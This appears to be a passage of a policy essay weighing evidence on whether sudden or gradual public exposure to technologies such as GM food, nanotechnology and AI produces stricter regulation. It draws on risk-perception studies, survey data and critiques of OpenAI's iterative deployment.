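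OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* ties this policy to the company's forecast of continuous progress. When OpenAI still expected AI to become transformative all at once, it was more cautious with its early text generator GPT-2 than the model's abilities seemed to warrant. It now expects to learn from each system how to make the next one safe. In *Our principles* (2026), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

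OpenAI has since asked for stricter rules. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Three months later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. It also endorsed four California bills, covering independent assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". So a jump moved even a developer towards stricter rules, although Lehane wanted frontier safety requirements to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the argument,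 because it sells the models that the policy tells it to release.

Critics doubt that frequent releases will keep progress gradual. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the past OpenAI models that were plausibly jumps, and expects more important jumps to come. He thinks the policy works only if developers also use it to find out when to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, goes further in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, arguing that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. On that view, a shock that led governments to halt development might do more good than gradual releases.

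Most people use only part of what a model can do, so releasing it doesn't necessarily make them aware of its other abilities. Someone who has used a chatbot for three years to write emails has had gradual exposure to the technology, but may still be shocked to learn that it can find flaws in a bank's software.

### The technopanic argument

Other writers who worry about alarm want fewer rules. Thierer (2012), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. People typically start with a frightening outcome, such as children becoming violent, claim that a technology such as violent video games will cause it, and conclude that children should not have that technology. Thierer objects that the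 causal claim is often unproven, that children differ, and that parents can screen what children see without a general ban. People in such panics often rush to judgment and feel an urge to "do something". Thierer would rather society learn to cope through education and experiment than regulate in advance.

Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied a similar argument to generative AI in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Their paper, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describes a four-stage cycle in which early trust gives way to rising panic, fears fade as people use the technology, and society moves on. They wanted policymakers to hold off on rules aimed directly at generative AI until the panic passed. Their examples of hasty policy were Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT, which the Italian government itself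 called unnecessary, and late amendments to the EU's AI Act.

Cinema shows how alarm can produce rules. Britain's film censors began in 1913 with two rules, against nudity and portraying Christ, and had seven by 1926. Herbert Samuel, as home secretary in 1916, blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as home secretary again, he told Parliament that cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused. Birmingham and Kent banned the gangster film *Scarface* that year, so some restrictions continued after the minister had changed his mind.

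But the historical cases provide little evidence about suddenness. Grady and Castro date the height of panic about cheap novels to the nineteenth century, when the printing press was centuries old, and the peak of fear about films to the 1920s, a generation after the first screenings. In both cases alarm grew as the technology became cheap and popular. These examples support the claim that panic can lead to bad rules, but they count against the claim that panic requires a surprise.

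The cases are also selective, since the critics of books, records and films now look foolish. Early alarm would look wiser if the list included asbestos and leaded petrol. The average for gut dread did not change between 1978 and 2013, which suggests that familiarity does not always calm people. Kuran and Sunstein take a more balanced view than the technopanic writers. They accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they propose to protect regulators from harmful cascades with peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of scientific information about risks. Safeguards like these would work whether a technology became known suddenly or gradually, so they are an alternative to managing the pace of disclosure.

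### Shocks that change little

Many shocks lead to hearings but no law. A surprise leads to a ban or pause through a chain of four steps. If each step followed from the one before it 70% of the time, only about a quarter of surprises would end in a ban or pause (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of research on focusing events, likewise describes them as openings for potential change whose effects differ by period and policy area.

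Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. The response depended heavily on whether experts were organised to push for change. A community of scientists and engineers could use each earthquake to press for prevention, but hurricanes long had no comparable group, and Congress mostly responded to them with relief money. Pictures of oiled birds made the harm from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill undeniable. The spill ended years of deadlock over liability, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The harm from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident was invisible and disputable, so supporters and opponents of nuclear power each claimed that the accident proved them right. Much of the stricter regulation that followed came from the nuclear regulator, under powers it already had.

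*Policy Shock*, a 2017 volume edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, examines how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, disclosure requirements, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. The response to a single event can also be mixed. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the government imposed a fast, forceful but short suspension of drilling and broke up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling, but Congress never passed a comprehensive law on drilling safety.

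The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan comes close to a test in which countries face the same technology and the same surprise, because the whole world learned of it at the same time. Within months Germany had closed eight of its seventeen reactors and passed a law to shut the rest by 2022, while Britain went on planning new ones. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002. The shock can't explain why the two countries diverged, but it probably explains the timing of Germany's decision, since the German government had extended the lives of its reactors only the year before.

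## The case that the technology and trust in its makers matter more than pace

The rival to the surprise explanation is that people want to restrict technologies they consider immoral, uncontrollable or useless, and technologies that come from people they distrust. On this view, they would reach the same verdict after a slow introduction, and a shock only changes when they reach it. Surprise should therefore affect how quickly regulation comes, while how strict, broad and lasting it is should depend on the technology and its politics. The split between Germany and Britain after Fukushima would then be the normal case.

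The evidence on perceived control comes from the research on dread risk. Moral objection, perceived benefit and trust each have their own evidence.

### Moral objection

Someone who thinks a technology is wrong in itself has no reason to accept it after a gradual introduction or a good safety record. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) measured how many Americans take this view of modified food. In mid-2013 they recruited a sample that matched the US population on age, gender and income, and kept the 859 people who passed two attention checks. They counted participants as absolute opponents if they disagreed with the statement "I do not oppose this" about genetically engineering plants and animals, and agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

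The researchers excluded 56 people who had accepted both statements. Of the rest, 64% opposed genetic modification. About 71% of these opponents, or 46% of everyone classified, were absolute in their opposition. Modified food had been in general use for about twenty years by then, so a recent announcement can't explain these answers, although many people had probably been eating it without knowing.

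Later surveys found similar attitudes in Europe. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) found that 93.1% of opponents in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States said they would disregard consequences. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) surveyed 636 Germans. On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of three absolutist statements against the technology, while supporters agreed with 1.42 of the matching statements in favor, such as that engineered plants should be allowed however great the risks. The gap remained between opponents and supporters who felt equally strongly.

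These people probably would not ignore the consequences. Gray and Schein (2016) point out in *No Absolutism Here* that most people would also want child prostitution banned however great its benefits, yet they object to it because it harms children. They reanalysed the 2013 data and found that perceived risk strongly predicted support for legal restrictions even among the supposed absolutists (coefficient 0.56), while disgust did not (0.08, indistinguishable from zero). Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) rejected this criticism in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*.

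Gradual exposure could soften the rules if opponents of modified food object because they expect harm, since years of safe use might change their minds, but not if they object regardless of the consequences. In a small pilot study by Scott and colleagues, 29% of people who first read and rated ten arguments for modified food were absolute opponents, compared with 35% of those who answered before seeing the arguments. The difference is small enough to be chance, and a few minutes of reading arguments is a poor substitute for years of eating the food.

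Moral judgements also help to predict which uses of AI people accept. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 US adults, who each judged 12 uses from a list of 100. They ticked which of five qualities applied to each use (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability) and rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was the least acceptable use, at 1.31. Average ratings of risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variation in acceptability between uses, and all five qualities explained 91.4%. Some of this may reflect people ticking bad qualities for uses they already disliked. When the researchers gave equal weight to those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, the figure fell to 46.6%, which is still a large share given that the model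 did not include how or when people first heard of each use.

In surveys, moral opposition can be hard to separate from fear of bad results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, therefore measured opposition in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions, using statements that did not mention battlefield performance or civilian casualties. Someone who agrees with those statements has an objection that making the weapon more accurate would not resolve.

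### What people get out of it

Europeans have judged genetic engineering very differently depending on what it is for. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, analysed a 1999 survey of 16,082 people about seven uses of biotechnology. They included putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines such as insulin, and making food higher in protein, longer-lasting or different in taste. For each use, respondents said whether it was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether society should encourage it.

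Three patterns of answers were common. Supporters saw a use of the technology as beneficial, safe and moral, while opponents saw it as useless, risky and immoral. Risk-tolerant supporters saw a danger but still wanted to go ahead.

| Share of those with one of the three patterns, 1999 | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 40% | 22% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 47% | 25% |
| Opponents | 13% | 53% |

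Most people who approved of the medicines thought they carried some risk. Gaskell concluded that usefulness was a precondition for support, and that the lack of any obvious benefit to shoppers may even have made modified food seem more dangerous. These percentages leave out everyone whose answers were incomplete or mixed, more than half the sample for food. Opponents made up 24% of everyone surveyed for modified food and 6% for the medicines.

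In an earlier survey, from 1996, support depended on usefulness and moral acceptability, and risk and safety did not seem to influence it, according to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. The researchers described moral doubts as a veto that could stop people from supporting even a useful application. That may explain why, in 1999, Europeans gave moderate support to cloning human cells for treatment but rejected cloning animals, even though the question described cloned sheep whose milk would help to make medicines. Medical use does not guarantee approval in the United States either. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *HGE Topline Report* (2026) found that Americans were ambivalent about human gene editing and that their views of its morality varied with religion, ideology and education.

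Familiarity was not enough to win acceptance for modified food in Europe. Among Europeans with one of the three patterns, opponents rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* surveyed 30,800 people. Nanowerk, a technology news site, reports that the survey found opponents outnumbered supporters three to one and that support had fallen, with fluctuations, since 1996.

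### Trust and its asymmetry

People who can't assess a technology themselves have to trust those who make and supervise it. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that this trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 imaginary news items about the management of a large nuclear power plant near their homes would raise or lower their trust. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only good news with a strong effect was the creation of a local board with legal power to close the plant.

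Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident is a definite event, whereas safe operation is mostly days on which nothing happens. People tend to believe sources of bad news more readily than sources of good news. And once they distrust an organisation, they avoid or discount information that might change their minds.

The asymmetry between good and bad news has limits. The two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's existing trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply also mattered. A company with a good reputation may therefore survive a surprise that would ruin a less trusted one. Europe's biotechnology regulators lacked this advantage in the 1990s, when *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997) reported a widespread lack of trust in public authorities' ability to deal with people's concerns. More recently, participants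 in a four-country European study of genome editing in farm animals doubted that anyone would use the technology responsibly, citing profit motives and corporate control, according to Faunalytics' *What The Public Thinks About Genome Editing In Farmed Animals*.

Trust is easier to lose than to gain, which complicates the case for gradual exposure. A staged release gives the public more chances to see the technology both succeed and fail, so it builds trust only if failures are rare enough. If one failure destroys as much trust as five successes build, a company needs more than five successes for every failure to gain trust overall.

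Experiments suggest that an organisation's conduct can change how dangerous a hazard seems. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993) describes three experiments with invented news stories about a government agency. Readers saw more risk when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy. In the third experiment, public outrage affected perceived risk, while the seriousness of the hazard had very little effect. However, outrage did not change what readers said they would do.

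In the 2013 survey on modified food, neither trust in institutions nor perceived benefit predicted support for legal restrictions once Scott and colleagues had controlled for perceived risk and disgust. Trust may still matter, because distrust may make people want restrictions by making the food seem risky. If so, controlling for perceived risk hides most of the influence of trust.

### Concealment

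People may resent a surprise mainly because they think someone hid the truth from them. If the makers of the wall-piercing microphone had announced it on the day it first worked, the public would have been just as astonished as it was by the newspaper's transcript, but nobody could have accused the firm of nine years of silence. Quiet introduction combines secrecy with slow change. Since both sudden and gradual change can be open or secret, an analyst has to record secrecy separately from pace.

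Scott and colleagues found evidence of this, though they had not predicted it. Their participants read four short stories about people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk. The researchers randomly varied whether the person in each story knew about the modification. In three of the four, participants felt more disgust when the person ate the food unknowingly. The researchers suspect participants inferred that the companies selling the food had deceived people. Similarly, after supermarkets withdrew modified products, Gaskell heard people in British focus groups complain that they had been eating unsafe things for years "and nobody told us".

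Slovic's list of damaging news items included a cover-up and falsified records, which also suggests that secrecy does its own harm. A surprise that the company announces itself may do less harm, but it still does some, because people will ask how long the company has known. The harm depends on whether they believe it hid something, and a company that kept quiet for a good reason, such as security, may still look deceitful.

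### Laws, lobbies and drafts

Public opinion becomes regulation only through institutions, which can produce strict rules without new public alarm. In 2018, the European Court of Justice put gene editing under the rules for older genetic engineering. Germany's genetic engineering law dates from 1990, and Jauernig and colleagues report that its rules on growing and distributing engineered food plants have hardly changed since. Eight European countries have barred particular crops under a "safeguard clause" in EU law, which lets a government ban a product without passing a statute.

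Organised interests affect how strict the rules are. Hochman, Graff and Zilberman (2012), in *The Political Economy of Controversial Technologies*, model a regulator who chooses how far to restrict a new product so as to maximise

C + a × I + b × N + e × G

Here C is the perceived welfare of consumers, I the profit of established producers, N the profit of the innovator and G the benefit to environmental groups. The weights a, b and e represent political influence. Every group except consumers tries to change the technology's reputation by supplying information, and consumers trust some sources more than others.

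In this model, tough rules follow when consumers gain little from a product and groups they trust report bad news about it, or when the product threatens influential producers. If a longer-lasting tomato saves a shopper €3 a year, a rumoured danger that she would pay €10 to avoid is enough to turn her against it. The same rumour about insulin would hardly sway a diabetic. Two otherwise similar countries can adopt different rules because their lobbies differ in influence or their citizens trust different sources. Hochman and colleagues offer this theory to explain the differences between American and European rules, but other theories could fit the same differences.

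A ready-made bill, such as the Superfund draft, also matters, because without one the public may lose interest before anyone settles the details of a permanent law.

### Can pace and trust be separated?

Defenders of the surprise explanation can reply that pace helps determine trust and perceived control. Gaskell found that people worried about "indecent haste" and wondered why companies were rushing ahead while the science was uncertain. *U.S. public opinion about the safety of gene editing* cites an argument that the lack of early public dialogue about modified organisms did "irreparable damage" to genetic engineering. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular AI use generally considered it more acceptable, and that the five moral qualities accounted for about 44% of that link. Experience may therefore change moral judgements, though people who already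 approve of a use are also more likely to try it.

The reply is strong because controlling for the effects of a cause can hide the cause itself. Suppose 30% of technologies that arrive gradually end up distrusted, compared with 60% of those that arrive suddenly. Governments ban half of the distrusted technologies and a tenth of the trusted ones, whatever their pace. The ban rate is then 22% for gradual arrivals (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) and 34% for sudden ones (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1). An analyst who compares only technologies with equal trust will find no effect of pace, although sudden arrival raised the ban rate by 12 percentage points. Pace may therefore matter even if it explains nothing more once trust is known.

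To test which position is right, researchers would have to measure trust, moral objection, perceived benefit and perceived control before disclosure, so that surprise couldn't have changed them. They would then compare suddenly and gradually disclosed technologies that had similar scores and whose makers hid nothing, in countries with similar laws and draft bills. If the suddenly disclosed technologies had stronger, broader or longer-lasting rules several years later, surprise would have made regulation harsher, whether or not it did so by damaging trust. If the rules differed only in when they arrived, the rival explanation, that the technology and trust in its makers matter more than pace, would be right.

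An experiment could separate the effect of concealment from that of surprise. Participants would all read about the same capability, but they would be randomly assigned to learn that its maker had announced it in steps, announced it all at once, or hidden it for years until a journalist found out. If only the concealment group wanted stricter rules than the gradual group, the cause would be secrecy. If the sudden-announcement group also wanted stricter rules, surprise would have an effect even without deception, at least on what people ask governments to do.

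## The case that gradual exposure makes people accept too much

Some people who worry about powerful technologies agree that gradual exposure leads to milder rules, but they think the mildness is the problem. If a technology becomes dangerous in steps that each look harmless, no single step gives anyone a reason to act, and a society can end up living with something it would have banned had it arrived all at once. Supporters of iterative deployment also expect people to adjust, but the two sides disagree about whether that means learning to handle a technology or ceasing to notice what it can do.

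### Steps too small to notice

In another version of the hearing-aid example, the firm sells each year's microphone openly, with its range printed on the box. Each model is 5 points more intrusive than the last, so the ninth scores 45. Parliament restricts the microphone once it seems at least 10 points more intrusive than what people consider normal. The ninth model would easily pass that limit if it were the first the public had seen. But if people treat last year's model as normal, each new one seems only 5 points more intrusive, and Parliament never acts.

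The outcome depends on how quickly people's idea of normal catches up. If they compare each model with what was on sale three years earlier, the gap reaches 10 points in the second year and Parliament acts then. Small steps therefore prevent a reaction only if people also forget quickly. In the model of slow institutions, concern built up month by month until it forced a law, but here it never builds up because it resets as people get used to each new model.

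AI releases can also make progress look slower than it is. Many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing when it came out in August 2025, and some took it as a sign that progress had stalled. Commentators worried that this would give officials such as David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, a false sense of security. ChatGPT had amazed people in 2022 because most had never used anything like it. Later reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were a big advance for a scientist with a hard problem, but someone who wanted a recipe was unlikely to notice. Even regular users may therefore miss how much the technology has improved. People who hold this view can still support iterative deployment, as long as someone also shows the public and officials what the new models can do.

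### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma that does not depend on anyone's perceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains his argument that governments can't control a new technology well at first because nobody knows enough about its harms. Those harms become clear only as people use the technology widely and build their lives and businesses around it. By then, the people who depend on it will resist controls. Gradual exposure gives officials time to learn about the harms while the technology's defenders organise.

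The dilemma is worse because an innovation's benefits tend to come soon and go to identifiable people, while its harms come later and are spread over everyone. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters described a similar problem in fisheries. When nobody is sure how many fish a sea can supply, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, and fleets catch too many.

Collingridge relied mainly on cases from the 1960s and 1970s, and regulators have fared better since then. Governments did eventually make manufacturers build cleaner cars, though millions of dirty ones were already on the road. As the number of cars grew, the harm became harder to deny, and engineers showed that cleaner engines were affordable. In cases like this, time helped the people who wanted stricter rules, because the damage was slow enough that they could lose the early arguments and still have time for later ones. They would not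 have that chance with a technology that could cause sudden or irreversible harm.

Some dangerous technologies also came under strict control with little resistance. Nuclear power and civil aviation are so complicated that experts struggle to calculate the chance of a disaster. But a limited number of competent organisations run them, and the possible disasters are so obviously dreadful that hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that such systems may contain too much precaution. If so, gradual exposure does not make people complacent about a technology whose worst outcome they can easily picture.

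The history of environmental problems also supports the normalisation argument. Smog from car exhausts, damage to the ozone layer and several other problems became prominent political issues soon after scientists explained how the harm occurred. But climate change reached the policy agenda two or three decades after scientists had confirmed that it could matter, and its basic mechanism had been known for more than a century. This is roughly what one would expect if people react to discoveries but not to slow trends. However, industries with a lot to lose also fought hard against climate rules. And although newly discovered harms got attention quickly, governments took longer to control them and argued more about how to do it than they did with harms whose mechanism was already familiar.

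Like some other technologies, AI is especially hard to control because one name covers many different activities. Officials may write a rule around a fixed definition, and small advances can fall outside it. A law against microphones that pick up sound through brick would not cover next year's model if it picked up vibrations from the window instead. Each redesign might look too minor to justify amending the law, so the rule would get weaker without anyone deciding to weaken it.

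### Experiments on gradual change

One set of experiments seemed to show directly that people accept a gradual change that they would reject if it were sudden. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) paid 76 people, mostly students, to approve or reject guesses about how much money was in a photographed jar of pennies. To approve a guess, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of any guess they approved, but faced a 10% chance of a check and a $5 penalty if it found they had approved a bad guess.

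The jars always held about $10. Half of the participants saw guesses of about $10 for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other half saw guesses that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. Both groups then saw identical guesses for six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of these and the abrupt group 24%. Approving a $14 guess earned 56 cents and carried an average penalty of 50 cents, so participants had little financial reason to approve or reject it.

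A second study, with 74 people, tested whether the slow rise had changed what participants believed. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting, they made their own guesses, which averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group.

These results are now very weak evidence. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Francesca Gino's co-authored papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. A failed replication can't prove that the effect doesn't exist, but anyone who believes in it needs other evidence.

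Better evidence comes from a study of tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues used 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county each week, and compared the temperature with the county's average for the same time of year in 1981–1990. They also controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users.

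People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded. After a county had experienced the same kind of unusual cold for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer prompted extra tweets. The results were consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

But extreme temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on them. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures made them more negative even after five to ten years of exposure.

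People can miss a very large change if their idea of normal shifts with it. If a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the weather about five years earlier, it will always seem 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after a century, when it has warmed by 5°C.

This is hard to apply to technology for two reasons. First, tweets about the weather are very different from demands for regulation, since governments can't control the weather. Second, the timescale is wrong for AI. If people judged AI as they judge the weather, they would compare the models of late 2026 with those of 2018 to 2024. ChatGPT did not exist for much of that period, so the change would look enormous. Normalisation could hide AI's progress only if people forgot much faster than they do with temperature, and the tweets can't show whether they do.

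The way data is presented can also make people see a sudden change where none occurred. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) describes experiments in which 799 people judged a town's climate from one of two kinds of data. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the same research, some participants saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend over time equally strong in both charts.

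Participants who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than those who saw the temperature chart did. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden change in the pattern, and they agreed more on when it happened.

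A developer that publishes a rising test score is showing people something like the temperature chart, while one that announces its model can now do something no earlier model could is showing them something like the lake chart. Gradual exposure therefore doesn't have to dull people's attention, because someone can always point out when a technology has crossed a threshold. But the sudden shift people perceive is partly an illusion, so the same method could also make ordinary progress look like a breakthrough. Participants were also judging how much a town had changed, so the experiments don't show whether they would have wanted anyone to act on it.

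### Does familiarity lower fear?

The normalisation argument assumes that people fear a technology less, or at least demand fewer rules for it, once they are used to it. Ratings of gut dread barely changed between 1978 and 2013, which is one reason to doubt this. More direct tests have given mixed results.

Repeated warnings may raise fear before they lower it. In an experiment at Peking University, 138 students each read three pages of short social-media posts. Depending on their group, they saw 3, 9, 15, 21 or 30 posts reporting illegal additives in an energy drink, mixed with posts on other subjects. In what the researchers call an inverted U, students who saw 9, 15 or 21 reports thought the drink riskier than those who saw 3, but those who saw 30 thought it less risky than the middle groups did.

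The downward half of the curve depends on a single group of students, for whom half the posts were about the same drink. They may have grown bored or suspected that someone was trying to persuade them. They also read everything in one sitting, which is very different from hearing about a technology now and then for several years. If the pattern holds over longer periods, a developer that regularly reports its failures should expect public worry to grow for some time before it fades.

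Nanotechnology, which involves making materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, gave researchers an unusual chance to study public opinion before any controversy. *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009) describes a review of 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. Three times as many people thought the benefits outweighed the risks as thought the opposite, and 44% had no opinion. Most people knew little about nanotechnology but weren't especially afraid of it, so there was little fear for familiarity to reduce.

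In several of these surveys, people who had heard more about nanotechnology were more favourable to it. This led to the familiarity hypothesis, which *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) defines as the idea that support will grow as awareness spreads. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the same research, tested the hypothesis on 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology, while another 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks.

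Among those who read only the definition, 81% of the people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But the familiar group also worried less about private guns, mad cow disease and the internet, which their knowledge of nanotechnology is unlikely to explain. People who like technology and free markets seem both to worry less and to learn about inventions sooner. Dan Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the polls had been "confusing cause with effect".

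The two paragraphs barely changed average opinion, at 2.65 against 2.66 on a four-point scale where higher numbers mean a more favourable view, but they moved two groups with similar starting views in opposite directions. The average rose from 2.65 to 2.81 among people who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom, and fell from 2.73 to 2.57 among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility.

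These shifts are small, and Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result to count as statistically significant. Reading two paragraphs is also very different from years of exposure. Still, the experiment suggests another way gradual exposure could lead to mild rules. If people divide along political lines as they learn about a technology, the legislature may deadlock and leave it unregulated, even though nobody has become complacent about it.

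Few researchers have followed the same people as they learned about a technology. *Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift?* (2010) reports early results from a panel of 76 US citizens, compared with 177 nanotechnology experts. At first the two groups had similar views about nanotechnology's risks and benefits and the need to regulate it. By the first follow-up survey, the citizens' views had begun to move away from the experts', especially about nanotechnology's risks to society. The panel is too small to reveal much about the country, but its members did not simply adopt the experts' views as they became more familiar with the subject.

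The strongest evidence that exposure can soften attitudes comes from Vermont, the only US state where mandatory labels on genetically engineered food have taken effect. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19%, although many people had expected them to frighten shoppers. Alliance for Science's *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (2018) reports that the sample was more than 7,800 consumers between 2014 and 2017, and that opposition fell in Vermont after the labels appeared while it continued to rise nationally.

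The estimate uses a method called difference-in-differences, which assumes that opposition in Vermont would have followed the national trend if there had been no labels. In a hypothetical case where average opposition fell from 3.5 to 3.3 in Vermont and rose from 3.2 to 3.4 nationally, the estimated effect of the labels would be a fall of 0.4 points, which combines the 0.2-point fall in Vermont with the 0.2-point rise expected without them.

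This comparison requires the two surveys to measure the same thing, but their questions differed slightly. According to Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018), Vermonters rated their support for or opposition to the food, while the national survey asked how concerned people were about it. People can become more concerned about a food without becoming more opposed to it. With only one state in the comparison, anything else that changed opinion in Vermont at the time would also look like an effect of the labels.

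Even if the estimate is right, it gives the normalisation argument little support. Modified food had been on sale for years before Vermont required labels, so the labels made people aware of something they had already been eating. The labels also gave shoppers a choice, and Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that this sense of control may explain the result, which would fit the earlier finding that lack of control contributes to dread. Opposition also fell after Vermont had adopted a stricter rule, the labelling requirement itself, so some people may have become less opposed because the state had acted.

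### Attitudes to AI as its use spread

AI is a good test of whether familiarity lowers concern, because its use has grown quickly. The Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025. The share of American employees who said they used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 40% in 2025 and 53% by the third quarter of 2026, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

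Concern did not fall correspondingly. Pew has repeatedly asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Pew survey of US adults | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Concern about AI rose sharply in the first months after ChatGPT's release, which fits the view that surprise causes alarm. Since then, use has grown a great deal and concern has hardly changed. That early rise occurred even among people who had heard a lot about AI. The share of them who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in December 2022 to 47% the following summer.

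However, in surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, which asked a different question, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because many Americans may have come to see AI's effects as mixed while remaining uneasy about where it was going.

People also came to describe AI in friendlier terms. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,790 usable answers from Americans asked to complete the phrase "AI is like" between May 2023 and August 2024. The answers ranged from tools and libraries to friends and thieves. As scored by language models, they became 41% warmer and 34% more human-like over the period. People with warmer images of AI also tended to trust it more. Yet over almost the same period, Pew's measure of concern about AI's growing role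 in people's lives went from 52% to 51%, so Americans apparently warmed to AI systems without becoming less worried about that role.

Comparing users with non-users can mislead us about whether experience calms people. Imagine ten people whose worry about AI ranges from 1 to 10, one at each level. The two least worried try it first, so worry averages 1.5 among users and 6.5 among non-users. An analyst might conclude that using AI reduces worry. A few years later the five least worried people use it, and the averages are 3 for users and 8 for non-users. Both groups look more worried, although no one has changed their mind.

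Something like this probably happens with AI, because enthusiasts tend to adopt a technology early, as they did with nanotechnology. It may also explain part of the link that Eriksson and colleagues found between experience and acceptance. Pew, Gallup and Cheng's group mostly surveyed different people each time, so they can't tell whether people changed their minds or different people started using AI. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they first used AI, or give access to a randomly chosen group.

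The national trend is still informative because it doesn't depend on who counts as a user. If using AI greatly reduced people's concern, and nothing else was raising it, national concern should have fallen as use spread. For example, if 60% of non-users and 40% of users are concerned, and using AI causes the whole difference, concern should fall from 56% to 50% as the share of users grows from 20% to 50%. Pew's figure fell by only two points between 2023 and 2025, so any calming effect was small or offset by worrying news about jobs, fraud and the technology's growing power.

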